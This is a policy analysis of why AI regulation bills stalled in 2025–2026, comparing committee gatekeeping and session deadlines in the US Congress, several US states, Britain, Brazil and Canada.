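In the Senate, a bill can stall even when the committee chair says he wants to move it. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, spent part of 2026 negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. By late September the talks had stalled, and both said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told the news site Semafor, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He said this frustrated him (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

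A chair with a majority on his committee can hold a markup without the other party. But Cruz would have needed at least seven votes from the Democratic side to end a filibuster, so a bill that only Republicans supported would have stalled on the floor. The 60-vote rule gave him a good reason to wait for Klobuchar. It also let either of them stop the bill without opposing it, by not agreeing.

Other senators tried to avoid committees altogether. The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" controlled by the companies. Kennedy told Everett and Gold that any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks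 AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to block it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026).

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made the same kind of request for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 29 September, and Cruz objected. Semafor published Cruz's complaint about the lack of agreement on his own bill the same day. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that both failed requests came from senators with AI safety bills and that Republicans made both objections.

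One senator's objection can block only the fast route. John Thune, the majority leader, could still have called up either bill and started the cloture process, though that would have taken several days. Nobody knows how many senators agreed with Paul, because once he had objected the others had no need to. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, understood that the decision lay with congressional leaders. They wrote to them that month asking for a vote on their own bill, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.

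### The proposal for a Senate select committee

Some senators have concluded that the committees themselves are the problem. In September Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, filed a resolution to create a Senate select committee that would deal only with AI and sit outside the usual committee structure. The committee would have the power to compel AI executives to testify and hand over their communications and financial records. The same month, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan panel to coordinate AI policy, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). In the House, Lieu privately suggested a similar committee to Democratic leaders in case they won the majority.

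The case for the panel rests mostly on speed and coordination. According to Faisal, Gallego said that Congress, as now organised, "cannot match the speed" of AI. No single committee is now responsible for AI as a whole, and committee members have many other subjects to deal with. The Office of Senator Gallego says the panel's tasks would range from national security and jobs to children, elections and energy, while four or five existing committees would each cover only part of that range.

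John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea after the election, in a letter of 19 November to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the candidates for majority leader. He wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and should consider a select committee with real power and resources. He added that it could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). By the next day Senate Democrats were openly debating how best to regulate AI quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

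Hickenlooper's reassurance addressed the objection that committee chairs, who wait years for their positions, would lose part of their subject to a new panel. Chairs can also reasonably argue that their staff already know the law. Someone who understands medical devices or banking may be better placed to write AI rules for hospitals or lenders than a generalist AI committee. And if the new panel's bills still had to go through the existing committees, the panel would add another stage for AI bills to clear.

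The House had a similar argument in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted a select committee on climate change and John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected strongly. Pelosi got her committee, but without the power to write legislation. Two years later, the House passed a major climate bill that came through Energy and Commerce, which by then had a different chair. The select committee drew attention to climate change, but replacing Dingell probably did more for the bill.

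The Senate's earlier attempt to work around its committees on AI also sent the work back to them. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, organised private forums where senators heard from technology executives, researchers and advocates. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a "consequential mistake". They had objected to it at the time, although they supported Schumer's aim of a bipartisan law. The Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who ran the forums, published a roadmap rather than a bill in 2024. The group addressed many of its recommendations to the existing committees and hoped they would keep seeking outside advice.

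Whether a select committee would help therefore depends on whether it could send its own bills to the floor, which its supporters tend to leave vague. With that power, AI bills would have to get through one committee instead of several, but a hostile chair would be harder to get around. Without it, the committee could only hold hearings and publish reports, and Congress already has plenty of both on AI.

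### Brazil's single committee

Brazil's main AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, would ban some uses of AI, set requirements for high-risk systems, and give people rights when an AI system makes decisions about them. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, using a draft by a commission of legal experts. The Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, which considered the bill and several rival proposals. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024.

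The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. When a bill falls within the subjects of more than three committees, the Chamber's president can send it to a single special committee instead, which addresses overlapping jurisdiction. The special committee on AI began work in May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro assigned to draft its report. But by the end of 2025, a year after the Senate's vote, the committee had not voted on a text, and Ribeiro's report had been delayed until 2026.

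So a single committee was not enough to get a quick decision. The Chamber can move fast when its leaders want it to. In August 2025, after a popular YouTuber's video about the sexual exploitation of children online caused a national outcry, deputies adopted an urgency motion on a child safety bill and passed the bill the next day. That bill had also come from the Senate in late 2024. The same route to the floor was open to the AI bill, but the Chamber did not use it. The comparison is not exact, because the child safety bill had a narrower subject and much broader support.

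Unlike in the United States, a bill that Brazil's Senate has sent to the Chamber remains pending when one legislature ends and another begins, under the Chamber's rules. The Senate's 2024 vote on the AI bill will therefore still count when a new Chamber takes office in February 2027, after the general election of October 2026. The special committee does not carry over, so if the old Chamber leaves the bill unfinished, the new one will have to decide again who handles it. If deputies amend the bill, the amendments go back to the Senate.

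### Whether a majority existed

Gatekeepers can explain a bill's failure only if it would have passed without them, and it is doubtful that the FRONTIER Act would have. Passing it in the House would have taken either nearly all the Democrats and a few Republicans, or most Republicans and some Democrats. Near-unanimous Democratic support was unlikely, because the Democratic commission had refused to support the June draft, which it considered inadequate, and the AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union had opposed its preemption clause. Most Republicans were unlikely to vote for new duties on AI companies over the objections of Scalise and Johnson. Some of the Democratic critics might have accepted the narrower July bill, but its five cosponsors are weak evidence that they had.

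Reporting from the time also supports this. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) found lawmakers "all over the map", even within their own parties, although Democrats generally wanted stricter rules. Members disagreed about whether safety testing should be mandatory and whether federal rules should override state laws. A large majority may well have wanted some AI law, but there could still have been no majority for any particular one.

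Some of the 11 bills that cleared House committees would probably have passed if they had gotten a vote, since bills that a committee approves usually do. Party leaders often refuse to schedule a bill that most of their own members oppose, even if it could pass with the opposition's votes and a few of their own. This practice is known as the Hastert rule, after a former Speaker. Johnson's statement that there would be no action on AI fits this pattern, though he may also have wanted to spare his members a difficult vote six weeks before an election.

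| Proposal in 2026 | Where it stopped | Was there a majority for it? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House Energy and Commerce | Probably not |
| 11 House bills | Waiting for the floor in mid-September | Probably, for some of them |
| Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Talks before a markup | No agreed text to vote on |
| Kennedy's and Warner's bills | One objection each | Unknown |

Gatekeepers, however, also affect whether a majority forms. Members can use a markup to trade amendments until enough of them support the result. A chair who refuses to hold one prevents that bargaining and can then say that there is no consensus. The lack of a majority for the FRONTIER Act is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But Obernolte and Trahan did not need Guthrie's permission to negotiate, and after two rewrites they still had not settled the dispute over state laws.

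A majority that wanted the FRONTIER Act would also have struggled to force it out of committee in time. The sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House left Washington about eight weeks later with a summer recess in between, so a discharge petition was probably not yet available. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and others had been pending for longer, so the lack of a successful attempt to bypass the leadership on those bills is better evidence of how much members cared.

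### New gatekeepers in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, so they will choose every committee chair and decide what reaches the floor when the new Congress begins on 3 January. Frank Pallone is expected to replace Guthrie as chair of Energy and Commerce. More than half of voters in the exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and the party argues that AI's rapid growth demands action (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026)).

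The FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the 11 House bills will all expire at the end of this Congress unless both chambers pass them first. Gallego's resolution will expire then too. Starting again on the 11 House bills would mean repeating committee work that members had finished by September.

In the House, the new majority could quickly advance bills that Johnson would not schedule. It will also give power to some of the people who objected to Trahan's draft. Lieu said in June that his commission would have its own framework ready for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, by the end of the year. If Jeffries prefers that framework, the FRONTIER Act could lose to a stricter Democratic bill in the committee where it stopped under Republicans.

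The Senate will be harder. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats, which would leave them at least four votes short of ending a filibuster. Cruz and Paul will still be able to object to unanimous consent requests, even though Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. A bill that passes the Senate will also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. To get Republican votes, Democrats may have to offer some preemption of state laws, which the unions and safety groups rejected in June.

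## The view that session deadlines decide, in Britain and the American states

A committee chair can kill a bill by ignoring it, but only because the bill dies when the session ends. If bills stayed alive until they were voted down, the chair would have to keep refusing year after year, and a new chair could pick up the bill where the old one left it. Some people therefore blame the end date more than the chair. Supporters have to get a bill through every stage before the deadline, so opponents can defeat it by delaying it long enough at any one stage. They can ask for another hearing, talk at length or request a few more months of consultation, all without voting against regulating AI.

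If session deadlines decide whether AI bills pass, extra time should save many of the bills that lapse. Britain and the American states are good places to test this because several sponsors there tried a second or third time to pass much the same bill. Canada's Bill C-27 is a poor test because the prime minister chose when to prorogue and nobody knew the date in advance.

### Lord Holmes's two bills

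Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023. According to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*, it would have created an AI Authority to make sure regulators in different sectors took a consistent approach and to look for gaps between them. It was a private member's bill, and most of those do not become law (Brown, 2023, *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*).

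The bill moved quickly through the Lords. It had its second reading on 22 March 2024 and its third on 10 May, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. On 24 April, peers dropped the committee stage, which they do when no member wants to propose amendments. So the bill passed partly because peers never examined its details. At third reading, Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, thanked the Labour and Liberal Democrat front benches for backing the bill's principles.

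Twelve days later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election. Parliament closed on 24 May and dissolved on 30 May, and the bill lapsed without a debate in the Commons. *The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, also reports that the bill had failed by the dissolution.

Holmes's bill would have struggled even without an election, though it looks like a clear case of a bill running out of time. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for private members' bills, and those from its own members come first. An opponent can keep talking until the day's sitting ends, which sends the bill to the back of the queue. Only the government could have given Holmes's bill time outside those Fridays, and Sunak's ministers preferred to leave AI to existing regulators.

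Holmes's second attempt is a better test of whether session deadlines decide a bill's fate. He reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025, when Labour, whose front bench had supported its principles, was in power. The session lasted until April 2026, so the new bill had more than twice as long as the first had needed to pass the Lords. But it never got a second reading, and Westminster Brief lists no activity on it after the day it was introduced. It lapsed when the session ended. In February 2026 Holmes was still calling for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill" in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026).

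### The British government's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and many people expected a bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session. The speech, on 17 July 2024, barely mentioned AI and contained no detailed bill, as Davies (2024) reported for Euronews.

The government then kept postponing it. In November 2025, Holmes was still asking ministers in the Lords when they would publish the consultation that was supposed to come before a bill (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025)).

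The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, didn't include an AI bill either (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). The closest was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test AI tools under controlled conditions with fewer safeguards. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, writes that the programme left wider questions about AI regulation unresolved. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to the growth bill and to the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

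The government never published an AI bill, so a session deadline could not have stopped one. A defender of the deadline view could reply that governments are short of time too, and that ministers gave priority to more urgent bills. That might explain a delay of a few months, but the session that began in July 2024 ran for 21 months, according to the Institute for Government. The next programme included bills on nationalising steel companies and building a northern railway (Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026)).

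### How the clock works in a state legislature

American states set more deadlines, starting earlier in the year. Many legislatures have a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must pass its first chamber for the second to consider it. In Georgia it falls on the 28th of the session's 40 working days. A bill that misses the deadline is usually finished for the year, although its sponsor can try to insert the text into a bill that met it. Opponents may therefore be able to stop a bill by delaying it for a week or two in March, without holding it up until the session ends.

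Bills are also at risk in the last days of a session, when hundreds of them are waiting for a few hours of floor time. Some chambers limit debate strictly, but in Connecticut members can by custom speak for as long as they like. If a minority without the votes to defeat a bill says it will debate it for eight hours, the leaders have to decide whether they want that bill more than all the others they could pass in that time, and they may drop it before anyone has made a speech.

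### Connecticut's three attempts

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, tried for three years to regulate private companies' use of AI. Bills there do not carry over from one year to the next, so he had to start again each year. His first two bills, both called Senate Bill 2, were comprehensive measures against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems in areas such as employment, health care and housing.

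The Senate passed the 2024 bill on 24 April by 24 votes to 12, two weeks before the session ended. It passed a heavily amended version on 14 May 2025 by 32 votes to 4, with three weeks left. Both times Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto and the House did not vote, according to Pluribus News. In 2025 Lamont said he worried that the bill would damage the state's technology sector, CT Mirror (2025) reported. Legislators did pass a ban on deepfake revenge pornography that year, and they included $500,000 for an online AI academy in the budget bill.

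Maroney's bill returned in 2026 as Senate Bill 5, with new allies. Attorney General William Tong supported many of its ideas from the first days of the session, according to CT Mirror. The House then agreed to take it up because Maroney and Lamont had reached a deal (IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*). The House passed it 131 to 17 on 1 May, and the Senate vote was 32 to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Lamont's office announced on 2 June that he had signed it, and described the law as a joint effort by Lamont, Tong and Maroney (Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026)).

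Maroney had to concede a lot for this. The rules on AI in employment, which apply to systems deployed from October 2027, mostly require disclosure. They do not require risk assessments, and the law does not mention "algorithmic discrimination", according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight. The final text was also a 67-page bundle of several proposals, including online protections for children and job training.

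Lack of time is a weak explanation for the first two failures. The House had two weeks left after the Senate vote in 2024 and three in 2025, but in 2026 it voted with only five days left in the session. Senate support for AI rules had not grown either, since the margin was the same in 2026 as in 2025. The main change was that the governor now supported the bill.

But the deadline probably made Lamont's threat more effective. House leaders had limited time, which gave them a good reason to drop Maroney's bill and work on bills Lamont would sign, so he never had to veto it. Without a deadline, the House could have passed the bill in July and made him choose whether to veto it. Maroney and two other Democratic senators already want another AI law in 2027, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (2026).

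### A second year for California's AB 1018

California's legislature works in two-year sessions, so a sponsor who cannot finish a bill in the first year can carry it into the second as a "two-year bill". But under the state constitution, the bill dies if it has not passed its first chamber by 31 January of the second year.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, used this option for AB 1018. The version she promoted in 2025 would have required companies and public agencies to tell people when an automated system helped make an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them or rent them a home. People could have appealed and had errors corrected within 30 days. Developers would have had to test their systems for bias or face fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

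The bill did well in every vote. The Assembly passed it on 2 June 2025 by 50 votes to 16. The Senate's judiciary committee approved it by 11 to 2 in July and its appropriations committee by 5 to 2 in August, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018*. But on 12 September, in the last hours of that year's sitting, Bauer-Kahan announced that it would have to wait until 2026. Her attempts at such a law had now ended this way three years in a row.

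Bauer-Kahan said the pause reflected a "commitment to getting this critical legislation right, not a retreat" (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025)). CalMatters (2025) reported that the delay would give her time to talk to Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents, including technology companies, hospitals and the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts. The council estimated that the bill could cost the state up to $300 million a year, and warned that courts might lose the tools they use to assess defendants before trial. Legislative staff also expected costs of hundreds of millions of dollars, but the true cost was hard to know because a report from the state's technology department had found that no state agency used high-risk automated systems.

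Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that in the last week of the session she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill AB 1018 than she had ever seen against another AI bill. Industry concerns "helped scuttle" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). But Gordon thought the bill could have passed, and said supporters had paused it to work with the governor. If she was right, they gave up a vote they might have won to get a bill Newsom would sign.

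The bill failed despite the extra year. It stayed on the Senate's inactive file until 21 August 2026, according to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site. Senators then had ten days left in the session, and they amended the bill that day and again on 28 August. The amendments removed criminal justice from the list of covered decisions, which should have met the courts' main objection, and let a company give people their first notice through a general statement on its website (GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026)).

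California's constitution requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so after the second set of amendments the Senate could vote only on the last day of the session, 31 August. The bill was ready for its final Senate vote on 30 August. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026), the official record, has no entry for the bill on the last day. The Senate never voted on it, and nobody had to explain why on the record.

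The bill probably needed more than a few extra days. It had been one vote away from passing the Senate for nearly a year, and time ran short at the end largely because of late amendments. Whoever asked for them, the amendments suggest that supporters were still looking for an agreement.

Other AI bills passed under the same deadline. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists bills on chatbots, health care, advertising and large online platforms, among other subjects. One of them, the No Robo Bosses Act, overlaps with AB 1018 but is much narrower. It stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and Newsom signed it, according to *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026). AB 1331, a workplace surveillance bill, was also in its second year, having failed to pass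 in 2025. The Senate passed it 28 to 5 on the last day, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes.

### The suspense file

Many California bills never reach the floor. If a bill would cost the state a significant amount, the appropriations committee in each chamber puts it on the suspense file, a list it goes through in one hearing shortly before a deadline. The hearing is meant to let members compare all the bills' costs at once. In practice, the committee's leaders settle the results beforehand, and a bill they "hold" goes no further.

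In one round of these hearings, the two committees dealt with nearly 1,000 bills in two hours and shelved about 220, according to LAist. They gave no explanations and often did not announce that they had held a bill. The Senate committee's results for 13 August 2026 cover hundreds of bills and give little more for each than "Do pass" or "Hold in committee" (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Hearing*, 2026).

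SB 1248, a bill on state agencies' use of automated decisions, shows that a bill can fail with little opposition. A policy committee approved it by 9 votes to 0 in April 2026. The appropriations committee voted 7 to 0 to put it on the suspense file, then held it on 14 May (LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026)). The committee may have had a good reason, such as the cost to agencies, but the public cannot know whether it did.

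AB 412, another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, would have required AI developers to keep track of the copyrighted works they used for training. It became a two-year bill in July 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that thought the bill would hurt small developers, welcomed the delay as a victory (Mullin 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*). The Senate committee then held the bill at its August 2026 suspense file hearing, when the two-year session had less than three weeks left and the bill could not be carried into another year.

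The suspense file is weaker evidence for the deadline view than it seems, because the calendar explains why committees decide so many bills on one day but not which ones they hold. In 2025 legislators also put off AB 1405, a bill to make independent AI auditors register with the state, according to LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices*. A year later the Senate committee let AB 1405 go forward at the same hearing where it held AB 412. Both bills had the same author and the same extra year, so the different outcomes came from the committee's judgment.

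### Colorado's deadline worked the other way

In Colorado, it was the critics of an AI law who were short of time. The Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024, was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination when using AI in important decisions, and to assess those systems' impact. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it in their 2025 session, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

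They could not agree on any changes. A session that ends without agreement usually produces no new law, but here it meant that a broad AI law would take effect on time. Supporters of the original act could simply wait, while businesses and the governor needed a majority for a particular set of amendments.

Polis called a special session in August 2025. Several competing bills failed there too, and legislators agreed only to delay the act's effective date, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. On 28 August he signed the five-month postponement, to 30 June 2026, and said the act as written would impose high costs on businesses and on state and local government (Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025)).

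In October the governor set up a working group that included legislators and the attorney general's office. Before the new date arrived, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the US Justice Department challenged the act in federal court, which stayed its enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). The attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

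Legislators passed a replacement in the last days of their 2026 session, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 act never took effect. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with several other broad obligations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The replacement had broad support in both parties, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, stressed how much of the original law it repealed (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

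The approaching date probably helped produce this compromise, though the lawsuit makes it hard to say how much. Colorado also shows that deadlines can move. When enough people with power wanted more time, the governor called a special session and legislators postponed the date. Governors in other states can call special sessions too, but Lamont had no reason to call one for a bill he opposed.

### Whether carry-over saves AI bills

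If session deadlines decide whether AI bills pass, states that carry unfinished bills over from one year to the next should lose fewer of them than states that don't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The states split fairly evenly on carry-over, so one should be possible, but a simple count of bills would mislead. Maroney's proposal would count as two failures and one success in Connecticut, while AB 1018 would count as a single failure over two years in California. A fair comparison would have to track proposals rather than bill numbers, and account for session length and party control.

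California, which has carry-over, has passed more AI regulation than any other state, according to CalMatters. It also has long sessions, large Democratic majorities and most of the leading AI companies, any of which could matter more than carry-over. The proposals that got a second chance are better evidence, although there are only a few.

| Proposal | First setback | Extra time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
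| Holmes's bill, Britain | Election in May 2024 | New bill, with over a year left in the session | No second reading |
| Maroney's bill, Connecticut | No House vote in 2024 or 2025 | New bill each year | Law in 2026, after a deal with the governor |
| AB 1018, California | Author paused it in September 2025 | Second year of session | No final vote |
| AB 1331, California | Did not pass in 2025 | Second year of session | Passed both chambers |
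| AB 412, California | Became a two-year bill in July 2025 | Second year of session | Held in committee |

Two of the five passed the legislature, one of them in a state without carry-over. Five cases are too few to estimate how much extra time helps, and the list leaves out proposals whose sponsors gave up after one attempt. But the list doesn't fit the strong version of the deadline view, that these bills mainly needed more time. Holmes's bill and AB 1018 got much more time and still failed, while Maroney's succeeded after he changed the text enough for the governor to accept it.

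Carry-over may even make delay easier. A sponsor whose bill can return next year has less reason to insist on a vote than one whose bill would die at the end of the session, and may agree to wait, as Bauer-Kahan did in September 2025. She avoided a probable fight with the governor but gave her opponents another year to organise.

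## The view that procedure only carries out political choices

Sceptics about procedural explanations think rules rarely stop a bill that enough powerful people want, and that a bill that dies in committee usually had weak support or a poor text. If they are right, AI bills should fail about as often as other bills, leaders should be able to speed up the ones they care about, and the AI bills that pass should be those whose sponsors won over the people who could have stopped them. Sceptics would also have expected that extra time would not save Holmes's bill or AB 1018, and it did not.

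### How often any bill becomes law

Most bills in Congress fail, whatever their subject. By 2 December 2026 the current Congress had enacted 149 of about 17,500 bills, and 87% had gone to a committee and got no further, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026). By mid-October it had passed the second-fewest laws of any Congress in four decades, according to DeSilver's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026). The previous Congress did somewhat better. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 275 completed measures out of 19,315, and the last public law in the National Archives' *118th Congress* is number 274.

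State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states enacted or adopted about 100 AI measures that year. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, tracked 210 bills that would affect private companies' use of AI and found that 20 had passed. Any total for 2026 is still provisional because a few legislatures sit all year.

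| Bills | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, all subjects, 2023–24 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| Congress, all subjects, 2025 to 2 December 2026 | About 17,500 | 149 | 0.9% |
| States, AI only, 2025 | More than 1,000 | About 100 | Just under 10% |

Suppose members of Congress introduce 150 AI bills in two years, and each has the average chance of passing. At the 2023–24 rate, about two would become law, and there would be a 12% chance that none did. At the current rate, that chance would be about 25%. Passing no AI laws in a Congress would therefore be weak evidence that AI bills face special obstacles.

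The same arithmetic applies to the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees in the summer of 2026. About 2,200 of this Congress's bills (13%) have cleared or bypassed committee, and 149 of those (roughly 7%) have become law. At that rate, fewer than one of the 11 would be enacted. The rate may rise a little before January, but it doesn't explain why leaders would not hold votes on the 11 bills.

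State legislatures generally enact a much larger share of their bills than Congress does, so their higher rate for AI bills does not mean that AI bills do especially well there. The fair comparison is with other bills in the same state.

These counts have other problems. Members introduce many bills to signal a position, without expecting them to pass. A serious AI bill with sponsors in both parties should have better odds than the average, so its failure needs more explaining than the average suggests. Members also often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and normally at most one of the two bills becomes law. Counts also miss proposals that pass inside larger bills. The AI research act of 2020 would count as a failed bill, although its text became law in the defence act. Congress has relied on such packages for decades, but News From The States reported during the last Congress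 that this did not fully explain how few laws that Congress had passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Statistics* warns against treating counts of bills and laws as the only measure of Congress's work, or the most important one.

A bigger problem for the sceptics is that gatekeepers and deadlines affect bills on every subject. If these obstacles killed most bills regardless of support, AI bills would fail about as often as other bills, which the sceptics also predict. The base rates are therefore evidence against the idea that legislatures single out AI, but they don't distinguish between procedure and weak support as the cause of failure.

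### The objections to AIDA

AIDA is a better case for the sceptics because so many people disliked it. Attard-Frost argues that it died in committee because it could not win the "confidence and political will" it needed.

In *Planned Obsolescence*, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa found AIDA much vaguer than the European Union's proposed AI act, which defined 44 terms while AIDA defined only nine (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023). The clinic wanted AIDA itself to define a high-impact system as one with a high or substantial impact on people's rights. It also wanted a regulator independent of the industry minister, and it objected that AIDA exempted the government. Canada's federal police had used Clearview AI's facial recognition software in breach of the Privacy Act, even though a government directive already limited automated decisions. Champagne's amendments later met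 only the demand for a definition.

Unions had more basic objections. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted AIDA "reconceived" around human, labour and privacy rights, as Attard-Frost recounts. The Canadian Union of Public Employees still called it "deeply flawed" after seeing the amendments. Organisations representing directors, screenwriters, composers and authors thought AIDA would do little to protect their members from generative AI. The Assembly of First Nations told the committee that the government would probably face a lawsuit for failing to consult First Nations while drafting the bill.

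Large technology companies had the opposite objection. In early 2024 they testified that the list of high-impact uses was too broad and included uses that posed little risk. Any amendment that satisfied either the unions or the companies would probably have made the other side more hostile. But in April 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and dozens of other researchers and executives had urged Parliament to pass AIDA without delay.

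Critics of the consultation often cite a figure from Champagne, who told the committee in September 2023 that the government had held more than 300 meetings about the bill with academics, businesses and civil society. Andrew Clement, an information scholar at the University of Toronto, analysed the department's list of these meetings and found that industry dominated it. The list covers all of C-27, so it can't show how many meetings were about AIDA. It also covers meetings held after Champagne tabled the bill, which was too late to shape the original text. Attard-Frost gives no count but writes that government records show AIDA was developed mainly behind closed doors with selected industry representatives.

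These objections explain why so few people outside government fought for AIDA, but they are weaker evidence that it failed because of its text. The House approved AIDA in principle by more than 90 votes in April 2023, ten months after its main defects had become public, and the committee never reached it. The government may have let C-27 stall in late 2024 because it no longer thought AIDA was worth defending, but its members on the committee blamed the dispute over the privacy tribunal.

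### Bill C-22 and the speed of a majority

In 2026 the same House of Commons moved much faster on another disputed digital bill. Bill C-22, the lawful access bill, would make it easier for police to get digital evidence. It would lower the legal standard for making a company identify a subscriber and let the government require companies to keep metadata (records such as when and where someone communicated) for up to a year. The Privacy Commissioner, Apple, the messaging service Signal and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce all objected, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026). Police chiefs called the privacy concerns "overstated", and investigators said they needed to identify anonymous accounts in cases such as child exploitation.

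The government introduced C-22 on 12 March, and it went to committee on 20 April. In between, the Liberals gained a majority. Murray and Ritchie (2026) reported in *MPs head home for summer break after Liberals pass contentious lawful access* that five opposition members had joined the party and it had won three by-elections, which let it take control of committees and pass bills without other parties' help.

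On 9 June the House debated a motion to let the committee split C-22 in two, much as Masse had proposed for C-27. Kevin Lamoureux, who had also argued against splitting C-27, moved that the House proceed to other business, and his motion passed by 167 to 161, according to the journals of the House of Commons (2026).

The government then used a programming motion, an order that sets a timetable for one bill in place of the usual rules. The motion, as published on openparliament.ca, gave the committee 30 minutes to finish debating the bill clause by clause. After that, members would vote on everything left without further debate. They could consider only amendments submitted by 4:30 p.m. on 15 June, a deadline that had passed before the motion was published. The House would skip debate at report stage and hold a short debate at third reading.

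Opposition members asked the Speaker to rule the motion out of order. He allowed it, though he was uneasy that some members might have known about the deadline in advance. He said the legislative process "is not immutable" and that the House had sometimes skipped the committee stage. He also reminded the government that "one day, the roles may be reversed", according to openparliament.ca.

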